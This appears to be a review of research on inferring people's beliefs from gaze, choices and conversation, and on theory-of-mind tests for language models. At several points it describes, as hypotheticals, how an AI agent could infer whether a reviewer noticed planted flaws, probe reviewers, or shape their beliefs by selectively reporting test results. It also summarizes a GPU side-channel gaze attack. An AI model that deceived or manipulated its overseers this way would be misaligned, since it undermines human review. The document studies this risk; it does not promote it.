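Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to Deceive*, staged a theft to find out whether people can beat the test by controlling where they look. Of 75 psychology students, 25 stole an envelope from a professor's office and were then told to hide their involvement. Another 25 learned the same details from a newspaper article and had no reason to hide them. The remaining 25 knew only that a theft had occurred. All 75 then looked at sets of four pictures for five seconds each, and half the sets included an item from the theft.

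The best models were 92% accurate at distinguishing students who had read the details from students who knew none. They were less accurate at distinguishing the thieves from the students who knew no details, scoring between 48% and 66% depending on the model, when guessing would score 50%. The most accurate model correctly classified 56% of the thieves and 76% of those students. Nobody had coached the thieves to avoid detection, and the researchers did not ask how they had done it, so some may simply have stopped paying attention to the pictures.

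Differences between the tasks may explain why the thieves could hide their recognition when Millen and Hancock's students could not. The students looked at one well-known face at a time, while the thieves saw four pictures of objects and could spread their gaze evenly among them. Five seconds also gave the thieves time to make up for an early glance at the stolen item, because the models used totals over the whole period.

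A similar experiment by Celniak and colleagues, which Milosavljević and colleagues discuss, identified with about 95% accuracy which participants were hiding a staged crime. They all had to inspect all four pictures, saw every set three times, and had their pupils measured. Gaze control therefore defeats only some versions of the test. No version shows how a person came to know something, and the newspaper readers gave the clearest signs of recognition even though they had stolen nothing.

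### Why recognition is easier to detect than understanding or agreement

The best model in the staged theft study distinguished the newspaper readers from the uninformed students with an AUROC of about 0.85, using a single comparison between a set with a stolen item and a matching set without one. LEXIC used eye movements from a whole paragraph and had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.55. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but there are good reasons for a large gap.

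In a concealed information test, the examiner decides in advance which piece of knowledge to look for and where on the screen it will appear. The examiner then compares how a person looks at that item with how she looks at similar items that mean nothing to her. A test of whether someone understands a paragraph has no such control, because nobody can show the reader an equivalent paragraph that she is certain to understand. The examiner can also repeat a concealed information test to improve accuracy, whereas a person can read a paragraph for the first time only once. In the staged theft, the best model was right about 77% of the time on single comparisons, and combining 16 of them for each person raised this to 92%.

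Recognition also tends to produce a quick response to a particular item, whereas understanding builds up over many words. A long look may mean that the reader is confused, or that she has understood the point and is thinking it through, so the observer can infer very little from it.

Agreement is even harder to infer. A reviewer may read a claim slowly because she doubts it or finds it important, and quickly because she accepts it or has already dismissed it. None of these experiments was designed to infer whether readers agreed with a text, so they provide no method for inferring an overseer's opinion of a document from her eye movements.

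An author who has planted a flaw can probably infer whether a reviewer noticed it somewhat more easily than someone could infer her general opinion. Like the examiner, the author knows which belief to look for and which part of the screen would prompt it. The author could also compare the reviewer's gaze on the flaw with her gaze on similar passages that are correct. But the flaw is new to the reviewer, and she may read it only once. She may also look straight at it without noticing it, just as the radiologists described in the first section had looked at most of the abnormalities they missed. These experiments don't show whether such an author could do much better than guessing.

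### Gaze data without access to the eye tracker

Gaze can reveal more than knowledge. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that used gaze to infer identity, gender, health and sexual preference. In the paper's own surveys, people in the United States and Germany were less comfortable with data that could reveal their identity or sexual preference than with data that could reveal stress or alertness. They were also less comfortable when other people would see the data.

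Some headsets limit what apps can learn about gaze. The Apple Vision Pro, for example, gives an app the button a user has selected but not a continuous record of where the user looks. In *EyeSpy*, Maynard, Amjad and colleagues (2026) got around such limits with an app that estimated gaze solely from signs of the graphics chip's workload, such as the frame rate. Apps can usually see these signs, and the workload depends on where the user looks because many headsets save computing power by drawing that area in fine detail and everything else more coarsely.

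On two headsets, the Meta Quest Pro and the Varjo XR-4, the attack's average error was between 2.9 and 4.4 degrees, compared with 2 to 3 degrees for a typical headset eye tracker. The researchers chose these devices because they could check the estimates against the true gaze, and did not test the attack on the Vision Pro. At a distance of 60 centimeters, 4.4 degrees is about 4.6 centimeters, which is precise enough to identify which of several large pictures someone is looking at, but not which word. The OneStop recordings are precise to the character, and the models that infer reading goals require data on which word the reader is looking at.

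Maynard and colleagues did not test whether the recovered gaze revealed anything about a user's knowledge or interests. They built detectors that recognized the attack from its effect on the headset's performance, with an F1 score of up to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Adding noise to the eye tracker's output, a common way to protect gaze data, would not stop an app that doesn't use that output.

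## Inferring beliefs from choices

A person's choices can reveal her beliefs even when she writes nothing and no camera tracks her eyes. For example, an auditor who opens one file before all the others may suspect that something is wrong with it. To infer that suspicion, an observer needs some account of how auditors behave when they are suspicious and when they are not.

### Inverse planning

Accounts of how we infer beliefs from choices usually assume that people act sensibly, given what they believe and want. *Inverse planning* reverses ordinary planning by working back from an action to the beliefs and goals that would have made it sensible. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) points out that without the assumption that people act sensibly, an infinite number of mental states could explain the same behavior.

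Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, allowed for some mistakes by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose the best action. Extended to include beliefs, their rule is:

P(action | belief, goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how well the action would serve the goal if the belief were true, and exp is the exponential function. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. If two actions differ in value by 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. When β is 0, she chooses at random, so the observer learns nothing from her choices. The observer uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule to infer the belief and goal from the action.

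In one of the 2009 experiments, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around the wall, viewers thought it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached faster through the gap. The model made the same inference, because it compares the action the agent took with those it could have taken instead.

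These experiments covered only goals, and the model assumed that the agent knew the whole maze. The same researchers later added beliefs, leading to Baker and colleagues' 2017 food-truck study. In that study, a version of the model that did not allow for false beliefs failed to predict what viewers thought the student believed (a correlation of −0.02). But a simple rule based on the direction of the student's movements, with weights fitted to the viewers' answers, did about as well on beliefs as the full model (0.77 against 0.78), though much worse on desires. An observer with enough past examples may therefore not need an elaborate model of the person to estimate a belief.

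The researchers also left out 5 of their 78 scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved as these scenarios described. But real people sometimes act irrationally. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) gives the example of a player who knows the best strategy in a game but departs from it out of emotion or habit.

### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that an auditor suspects file A. The observer also estimates that she would open A first with probability 0.8 if she suspected it and 0.3 if she did not. She opens A first. Bayes' rule gives:

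P(suspects A | opens A first) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40

The estimate has doubled, but she still probably does not suspect the file. Later she has to decide which file's invoices to request first, and she picks A again. Suppose the same two probabilities apply, and the two choices are *conditionally independent*. This means that for an observer who already knew whether she suspected A, the first choice would be no help in predicting the second. The calculation now starts from 0.40:

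(0.8 × 0.40) / (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64

If she requested A's invoices first only because that file was already open on her desk, the choices are not independent. The second choice adds no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 0.40.

Overlooking the order of the list would be a worse mistake. Suppose A is first in the list and she always works from the top. She would then open A first with probability 1 whether she suspected it or not, so her choice carries no information and the estimate should stay at 0.2. An observer who overlooked the order would still reach 0.64 after two such choices and 0.97 after five, becoming more confident with more data even though the estimate was no better.

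Search engines had this problem with clicks. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes how people tend to click results near the top of the page even when better ones appear lower down. Researchers measured this *position bias* with eye tracking, and search engines improved their rankings by allowing for it.

### When beliefs and preferences explain the same choice

Even if the order of the list doesn't affect the auditor's choice, that choice is ambiguous in the same way as an even split in the ultimatum game. She may think file A is likely to contain an error, or she may care more about errors in that file. Suppose she opens the file with the highest value of p × v, where p is the probability she assigns to an error and v is how much she wants to find it. File A scores 6 if p is 0.6 and v is 10, but also if p is 0.1 and v is 60, so the same choice could reflect a strong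 suspicion or a weak one.

Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*. Let (b, g) and (b′, g′) be two combinations of belief and goal. The observer cannot tell them apart if, for every behavior the observer could record,

P(behavior | b, g) = P(behavior | b′, g′)

Bayes' rule then gives:

P(b, g | behavior) / P(b′, g′ | behavior) = P(b, g) / P(b′, g′)

Seeing the person's choices does not change how likely the two combinations are relative to each other, so an observer who favors one does so because of prior assumptions.

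In the version of the food-truck study described earlier, the student turned back from a Lebanese truck, so Lebanese food was evidently not what he wanted most. In another version, he found an empty parking space around the corner, and neither the viewers nor the model could tell whether he had wanted Mexican food and expected a Mexican truck, or wanted Lebanese food and expected a Lebanese truck.

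An observer can separate two such combinations by finding a situation in which they lead to different behavior, or by learning the person's preferences separately. In the study's second experiment, viewers knew how a man ranked three food carts but could not see where the carts were. They inferred the likely location of each cart from his path, and the model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91.

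Another way is to hold the stakes constant. Someone could offer the auditor a choice between $10 if file A contains an error and a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of paying $10. The prize is the same either way, so how much she cares about errors in A should not affect her choice. The auditor who thinks an error has a 60% probability would bet on the file, and the one who thinks it has a 10% probability would take the ticket. An observer could also shuffle the list of files or ask her what she suspects.

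An outsider who only watches cannot do any of this, but an AI system that submits work for review may be better placed, because it can vary the order and content of what it submits and see how the reviewer responds.

### Knowledge tracing

The problem is easier in tutoring software because students usually want to answer correctly, so differences in what they want matter less. *Knowledge tracing* estimates what a student knows from a record of right and wrong answers, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly than any other way of inferring knowledge from choices.

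The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which treats each skill as something a student either has or lacks. As Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) explain in *FoundationalASSIST*, it uses four probabilities: that the student has the skill at the start, that she learns it between questions, that she guesses correctly without it, and that she slips and answers wrongly despite having it. If m is the current estimate that she has the skill, then:

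P(correct answer) = m × (1 − slip) + (1 − m) × guess

Suppose the starting estimate that a student has a skill is 0.20, and the probabilities of learning, guessing and slipping are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.10. The chance that her first answer is correct is then 0.18 + 0.16, or 0.34. If she answers correctly, the estimate that she already had the skill rises to 0.18/0.34, or about 0.53, and the chance that she has just learned it raises the estimate to 0.60. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to about 0.18, also after allowing for learning.

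Newer methods predict the next answer directly. Performance factors analysis counts a student's past successes and failures on each skill, and deep knowledge tracing trains a neural network on the whole sequence of answers. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compared six models on students who were not in the training data. The table shows the AUROC for three of the models.

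| Data | Bayesian knowledge tracing | Performance factors analysis | Deep knowledge tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US school mathematics | 0.567 | 0.709 | 0.750 |
| Korean test preparation | 0.571 | 0.623 | 0.628 |
| Australian university database course | 0.514 | 0.711 | 0.772 |
| Taiwanese school mathematics | 0.508 | 0.672 | 0.701 |

Other recent work on the US data gets similar results for the best models. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) reports 0.775 for a model that uses only information available before the student answers. More complex models do not always predict better. In *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*, Saputra (2026) gave a neural network and a much simpler statistical model the same 20 previous answers, and the simpler model predicted slightly better.

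Knowing a student's history improves plain accuracy only modestly. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) report that their best specialized model predicted 72.8% of answers correctly, compared with 66.5% for a baseline that ignored the history. Three general-purpose language models scored between 58.6% and 66.5%, but they were small and are now old. Worden and colleagues tested larger open-weight models, and the best was about five percentage points more accurate than always predicting a correct answer. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, predicted 85.4% of the correct answers but only 12.6% of the wrong ones. A current frontier model might do much better.

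All of these scores measure how well a model predicts the next answer. They don't measure whether it is right about what the student knows, because nobody has an independent record of that. The probability that a student has a skill can differ a good deal from the probability that they answer correctly. In the worked example, a student who certainly has the skill still has only a 0.90 chance of answering correctly. Meng and colleagues applied the same cutoff of 0.80 to different models' outputs on the US data to decide when a student could move on from a skill. With Bayesian knowledge tracing, whose output is the probability that the student has the skill, students could move on in 89% of cases. With deep knowledge tracing, whose output is based on the probability of a correct answer, they could move on in 11%.

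Which wrong answer a student picks can reveal more than whether the student was right or wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 3 × 4?", with 20 among the choices. A student who picks 20 has probably added before multiplying, which suggests a specific false belief about the order of operations.

The same method could in principle infer what a code reviewer knows. An AI agent that had submitted many flawed programs would have a record of the kinds of flaw she caught and missed. A slip would be a missed flaw of a kind she normally recognizes. But the students in the US data answered an average of about 89 questions, and a reviewer may see far fewer flaws of any one kind. These studies did not test the method on reviewers.

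### Why predicting behavior is not enough to help someone

Kleinberg et al. argue that many algorithms predict behavior when their designers want to know about a mental state. They call this an *inversion problem*. Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and so keeps only small bags in the house. The pantry records how quickly they disappear and orders larger ones. Its predictions are accurate, but the larger bags lead the owner to eat more Doritos than they want to.

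Expert judgment raises the same problem. Developers often train medical AI on radiologists' diagnoses, because they seldom have an independent record of what was wrong with the patient. But radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. An algorithm trained to predict these diagnoses therefore learns the effects of the radiologists' fatigue along with their expertise. Kleinberg et al. acknowledge that they have less direct evidence of harm here than for social media.

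Kleinberg et al. cite an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that ranks posts placed posts from friends of another ethnic group lower, even though users said they valued them just as much. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show this pattern. Kleinberg et al. attribute the difference to people choosing friends deliberately but scrolling through posts almost automatically.

More data of the same kind would not solve the problem, for the same reason that more choices did not help the observer who overlooked the order of the auditor's list. Kleinberg et al. instead recommend comparing automatic behavior, such as clicking, with more deliberate behavior, such as reading an article to the end. They also suggest surveying a small sample of people to learn how behavior relates to what people want, and building mathematical models of that relationship. But by "preferences" they mean what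 people would choose on reflection, which they accept that nobody can measure directly. A designer who overrides someone's choices based on such an estimate could easily be wrong.

Their argument applies to designers who want to help people. A party that only wants a radiologist's approval has no inversion problem, because it needs to predict only the verdict, including any errors due to fatigue, just as a litigant might predict a judge's decision from past rulings.

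### Inferring motives from computer use

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer people's motives from what they did on their computers. Participants installed a program that took screenshots as they worked, for at least four days. One language model described what each person was doing, and another looked for patterns and tensions in each day's descriptions and proposed motives to explain them. The second model then analyzed its proposals in the same way to find motives that recurred across several days. One inference was that a participant used productivity tools mainly in reaction to a backlog of work, rather than to prevent one.

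Nine participants rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. Inferred motives averaged 1.30 for accuracy and an earlier system's more factual statements averaged 1.72, but the difference was not statistically significant. The motives scored much higher for revealing something important about the person (1.17 against −0.37). In a second test, 12 other participants rated actions that an AI assistant proposed to take for them. Actions based on inferred motives scored higher for meeting the person's underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale) and the same for immediate usefulness.

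Only the participants judged accuracy, as in Monteiro and colleagues' study of ChatGPT users, so this is weak evidence that the motives were correct. The researchers did not mix in motives inferred for other participants, so the study does not show whether people could tell their own from someone else's.

The method also faces the identifiability problem. Zhao and colleagues note that juggling administrative tasks may suggest that someone takes on too much, or that she is putting off something harder, depending on which other observations the model uses. Some inferences were clearly inaccurate. The system treated one man's cooking with friends as a problem for his research, and it formed a misleading picture of a woman it had observed only during spring break.

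The system infers motives rather than beliefs, but it could still reveal a lot about a person. One participant said a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach the same conclusion about her. Zhao and colleagues warn that others could use the method for surveillance or persuasion, and call for explicit consent.

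## What theory-of-mind tests show about AI models

Researchers who infer a person's beliefs from their writing, gaze or choices can rarely check whether they are right. Theory-of-mind tests usually avoid this problem by using fictional characters. The test writer decides what each character saw, and the correct answer follows from that.

Theory-of-mind tests bear on three abilities: answering questions about a character's beliefs, using a belief to choose a good action, and estimating what a real person believes from conversation. A model can have one without the others, and most tests measure only the first. A model trying to get past an overseer would need to estimate what the overseer believes and then act on that estimate.

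### The false-belief task

In a false-belief task, a character believes something that the reader knows to be wrong. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the best-known version. Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and while she is away, Anne moves it under the couch. The reader must say where Sally will look when she comes back. Answering "on the table" requires keeping Sally's belief separate from the facts. In another version, a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn but can't see inside.

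Kosinski gave both kinds of task to 11 language models and reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children. In the same year, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. But Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to a task could make models fail it. When he made the popcorn bag transparent, models that had passed the original task still answered that the character would expect chocolate.

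These models are now several generations old, and the altered tasks tested more than theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues gave them to people, who also did worse than on the originals, though still better than the models. Hu and colleagues point out that a reader of the altered story also has to work out what the plastic's transparency implies, which takes physical knowledge as well as reasoning about minds.

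Models can also be right for the wrong reasons. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may answer that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. To measure how much a shortcut can help, Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, asked a small model what one character thinks another believes about the color of an object. The model was right 28% of the time when the story mentioned two colors, and 94% of the time when it mentioned only one, which the model could just repeat.

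### Answering questions about characters

*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest recent comparison, testing 12 models on 11,117 multiple-choice questions from nine existing benchmarks. The best score was 73.2%, from Jev-1.13, a model that picks from listed options instead of writing text. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 71.6%, and GPT-5.6-Luna, from 2026, scored 70.9%. Models improved greatly at most other tasks between those years, so these questions probably don't measure much of what changed.

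Despite the near tie, the results differed between benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Luna did better than GPT-3.5 on Hi-ToM (64.9% against 55.8%), which has questions about what one character thinks another believes. It did worse on SimpleToM (49.7% against 55.2%), which also has questions about how characters will behave and how to judge their behavior. Each SimpleToM question has two answer choices, so guessing would score about 50%.

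Jev also gives a probability for each answer, but on some benchmarks its confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy. When it was at least 90% confident, it was wrong 1.8% of the time on the ToMATO benchmark and 34.9% on SimpleToM. Someone using such a model to predict what a reviewer had missed might not know which predictions to trust.

A model can answer a theory-of-mind question correctly and still be wrong about who knows what. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, yet also attribute to Bob the belief that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should think she still believes the ball is in the box.

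To find such errors, the researchers asked models to list every relevant belief of every character in 895 short stories, and scored the lists by F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 61.6%, and correctly answered 80.7% of ordinary questions about the same stories. Gemma-3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last of nine models at answering questions. When the models labeled beliefs that the researchers supplied, judging whether a piece of information was private, shared or public was one of their weakest points.

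The 61.6% figure is uncertain because it depends on the judgments of AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had agreed most closely with human annotators on 21 trial stories, wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 judged which beliefs matched. Replacing GPT-5 with a Llama model raised scores by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking stayed much the same.

Neither study compares these scores with people's. In a 2025 survey, Nguyen reported that most models did much worse than people on several of the benchmarks Chung and colleagues used, but that finding is about earlier models.

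### Using a belief to act

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could act on what their partners knew. It placed small teams of AI agents in a simulated house. Each agent could enter only some of the rooms, had private information, and could send only a few messages. In one failed attempt, an agent opened a fridge as required but never told the teammates who needed to know. *EnactToM* also asked the agents at the end of each attempt what their teammates knew.

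On the hard tasks, the seven models, which included GPT-5.4 and o3, answered an average of 45% of the belief questions correctly, but none completed any task in all three attempts. Requiring three successes exaggerates this contrast, though even single attempts succeeded only 3% to 8% of the time.

The choice of tasks explains part of the gap. The program that wrote the hard tasks worked mainly from examples that leading models had failed, so low scores for acting were expected. On the standard tasks, which drew on somewhat fewer failures, Gemini-Flash succeeded in 42.5% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. The results therefore show that a model's scores for reporting a belief and for acting on it can differ, but not that acting is always harder.

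### Bringing about a chosen belief

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the false-belief task by giving a model a belief to produce in Sally rather than asking it what she believes. The model could move characters between rooms and move or change objects, but it could not persuade anyone by talking. For example, to make Sally wrongly believe that the sandwich is on the table, it could let her see the sandwich there, send her out, and then move it. Harder goals required producing several beliefs at once, or a belief about another character's belief.

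GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks. Forty people attempted the same tasks with a click-and-drag display, and GPT-5 was the only one of the six models to outperform them. People performed more evenly across settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Both people and models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider a good sign for safety, but the difference was much smaller for GPT-5.

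For every task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal was already met and asked the model questions about it. The table compares the two versions on the 440 false-belief tasks, using percentages calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
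| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

Ranking these four models by how well they answer questions gives the exact reverse of ranking them by how well they act. Choosing the most capable manipulator by its answers would therefore have picked out the least capable one. GPT-5 also succeeded at 74 tasks even though it had failed the questions about them.

A coding agent could use a similar method on a reviewer. By choosing which test results to report, the agent could shape what she believes about the program without arguing for anything. But the characters in the experiment went wherever the model sent them and observed whatever happened there, and the model knew exactly what each had seen. In the persuasion game described in the first section, o3 did well against a programmed target when it had this kind of information and badly when it had to find it out. GPT-5 is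 more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better at both.

### When the user is mistaken

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) tests whether AI models can confirm a belief that a user has just stated. In its benchmark, KaBLE, a user might say they believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then ask, "Do I believe that?" The answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true. Yet 15 models, including GPT-4o, confirmed only 54.4% of false beliefs, compared with 92.1% of true ones. When the false belief belonged to a third person, such as James or Mary, they confirmed it 80.7% of the time.

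In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated this test on 10 newer open-weight models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

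In their written reasoning, the models often checked whether a claim was true, although the question was only about what the user believed. Accuracy on false claims was 25.1% when they did this and 75.8% when they did not. For expressions such as "I believe" and "I think", instructing the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, while instructing them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models could therefore track the user's belief, and much of the failure came from confusion about the task. The study did not cover the leading closed models.

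In ordinary use, people make requests that depend on their beliefs and rarely ask an assistant to confirm the beliefs themselves. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who sees an error message about a missing package and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so an agent that only does what it was asked will leave the error in place.

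BASIS contains 390 such cases, covering software, education, culture and personal preferences. Another model scored the answers against a checklist for each case. In the first condition, the researchers asked the model separately for the user's belief and for a solution. In the others, they told the model to infer the belief, either from the request alone or from the request and ten turns of earlier conversation, and to use it in the solution. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over the four subjects.

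| Model | What was scored | Asked separately | Told to use the belief | Told to use the belief, with ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Belief | 45.6 | 54.6 | 69.1 |
| | Solution | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Belief | 45.9 | 51.7 | 68.3 |
| | Solution | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Belief | 55.9 | 58.1 | 66.1 |
| | Solution | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |

Telling the models to use the belief helped, and in most comparisons it helped more than generic instructions to reason step by step. Conversation helped far more. Giving models the beliefs of unrelated users made their solutions worse, which suggests that the content of the belief matters, not just the extra thought.

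But a language model invented the users' beliefs and simulated their conversations, and the researchers discarded cases that contained too little evidence to infer the belief. Real users may leave fewer clues. Ruan and colleagues also examined real exchanges between programmers and coding agents. They judged about 47% of the programmers' instructions incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agent recognized the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases.

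### Estimating what real people believe

There is much less evidence on real people, and it is harder to interpret. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used recordings of six two-person teams. One member searched a building while the other, who had an incomplete map, gave directions by audio. Three models and two human annotators read the transcripts and recorded after each remark what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do. The annotators then repeated the work with video of what both team members could see, and these second annotations served as the answer key.

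All three models attributed more beliefs without supporting evidence than the human annotators did. Across the six conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 made 1,510 such attributions, o3-mini 645, Gemma 446 and the annotators 233. But the annotators made many other errors, and had more mismatches in total (1,578) than o3-mini or Gemma (1,265 each). Some of the team members' beliefs probably couldn't be inferred from what they said.

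The counts are unreliable. Each model identified the mismatches in its own records, and Claude identified those in the human ones. When the researchers checked one conversation, only 52% of the mismatches Claude had found in the human records were correct. The answer key was also an interpretation, since it recorded what two annotators inferred from the video, not what the team members reported believing. Current models might do much better, but showing this would require a more reliable record of what people believed.

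### The dispute over whether the tests are valid

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for language models. A child's answer on the Sally-Anne false-belief test tells psychologists a lot because people tend to reason consistently, so a child who answers correctly can probably also act on that understanding. Language models lack this consistency. Riemer and colleagues therefore distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. A model playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock might predict "rock" every time and still fail to play paper.

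According to *Position*, models could predict well and adapt poorly, or the reverse. Its evidence comes from simple games with partners who follow very simple rules. A later survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the same problem as a gap between knowing and doing.

Other critics question the test items. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, reviewed 16 studies and found that fewer than half had checked for patterns that only a machine might exploit. None of the studies that did found models doing better than people. Wagner, Alon and colleagues, in *Mind Your Theory*, object that benchmarks skip the step of deciding whether to think about someone's beliefs at all. The BASIS results support this objection, because the models produced better solutions when researchers told them to take that step.

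Slater and colleagues found no clear difference between GPT-5's scores for answering questions and for completing tasks. The gap between the two is therefore not a fixed feature of language models, which counts against the strongest version of the criticism. But GPT-5's answers did little to predict which tasks it would complete, which supports Riemer and colleagues' doubts about using answers to measure how a model acts.

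Steele and colleagues found some evidence against the claim that models succeed only through shortcuts. They randomized the order of events and always mentioned two colors, and models with about 7 billion parameters still worked out which color a character had seen. They also copied a small part of a model's internal state from a case in which a character believed a cup was red into a case in which she believed it was blue, and the model's answer changed to red. A separate part of the state controlled whether the model answered with the character's belief or the true color. This is good evidence that the models represent belief and reality separately, at least in short passages about cups and colors, but it does not show that they would use the belief to act.

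Hu and colleagues think part of the dispute is about definitions. Some researchers ask whether models give the same answers as people, and others ask whether models reach those answers in the same way. The answer to the second question matters for the science of minds and affects how far a result will generalize. For an overseer, though, an accurate prediction is equally dangerous however the model reached it.

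### What a high score says about predicting an overseer

A model that does well on false-belief stories can work out what someone is likely to believe from an account of what that person saw. Given a log of the code review from the first section, such a model could soundly infer that the engineer does not know about flaws in a file she never opened, an inference that would be useful to a dishonest agent.

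It would be less reliable for the files she did open. In the standard stories, a character who sees the sandwich move knows where it is, but real reviewers may look at a flaw without noticing it, like the radiologists described earlier. A model that treated looking as knowing would assume the engineer knew about every flaw on her screen. The stories do not test whether a model can tell which flaws a reviewer noticed.

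The characters in these stories are also generic. Any attentive person in Sally's position would expect the sandwich to be on the table, so a model can predict her belief without knowing anything about her. But two engineers may read the same function and reach different conclusions because one has seen that kind of bug before. Predicting this takes evidence about the individual, and a high score on the stories does not show that a model can find or use such evidence.

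A low score is not very reassuring either. The models that confirmed only half of their users' false beliefs did far better after one added instruction. GPT-5 answered fewer questions correctly than three other models, but it was much better than them at producing false beliefs.

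## How language models represent their users

Theory-of-mind tests measure a model's output, which may not reveal what the model has inferred about the user. Researchers can also look for its *user model*, an internal or stored estimate of who the user is and what they know, believe or want. The internal estimate exists only in the numbers the model computes as it processes the text of a conversation. Many AI agents also keep a stored estimate in memory for later use.

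### Reading an attribute and testing whether it matters

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that reads an attribute from them. For each possible value k of the attribute, it computes:

scoreₖ = wₖ · h + cₖ

Here h is the list of activations, wₖ is a list of weights and cₖ is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The probe outputs the value with the highest score. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, and the constants are zero. If the weights are 1 and 0.5 for "novice" and 0.5 and −1 for "expert", the scores are 1.5 and 2, so the probe outputs "expert". Researchers find the weights by training the probe on conversations for which they already know the correct value.

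In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to find approximate representations of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B. They showed the readings on a dashboard, where users could also change them.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that it affects the model's answers. To test this, researchers *steer* the model by changing its activations and checking whether the output changes. One common method takes the average activations for two groups of conversations, such as those with novices and those with experts, and adds the difference:

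h′ = h + α(μ_expert − μ_novice)

The number α sets the strength of the change. Because any large disturbance can alter the output, researchers also test a random vector of the same size for comparison.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether implicit cues about a user's race, gender or age changed the recommendations of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to write matched conversations with and without cues associated with a particular group, such as a question about playground games. None named the group, and all ended with a request for five movies. Cues associated with Black people and with children changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with White people changed them in none. For the two sets of cues that affected all five models, recommendations changed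 more in conversations where the models' activations changed more, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.85.

The researchers then suppressed the direction associated with race in the model's activations. At the highest strength, this reduced the share of race-associated movies that Qwen3-8B recommended by 9 to 13 percentage points, while suppressing a random direction made almost no difference. Across three smaller models, though, suppressing an attribute's direction significantly reduced the matching recommendations in only 7 of 18 settings. Recommendations associated with the conversation's other attribute stayed the same in only three of those seven.

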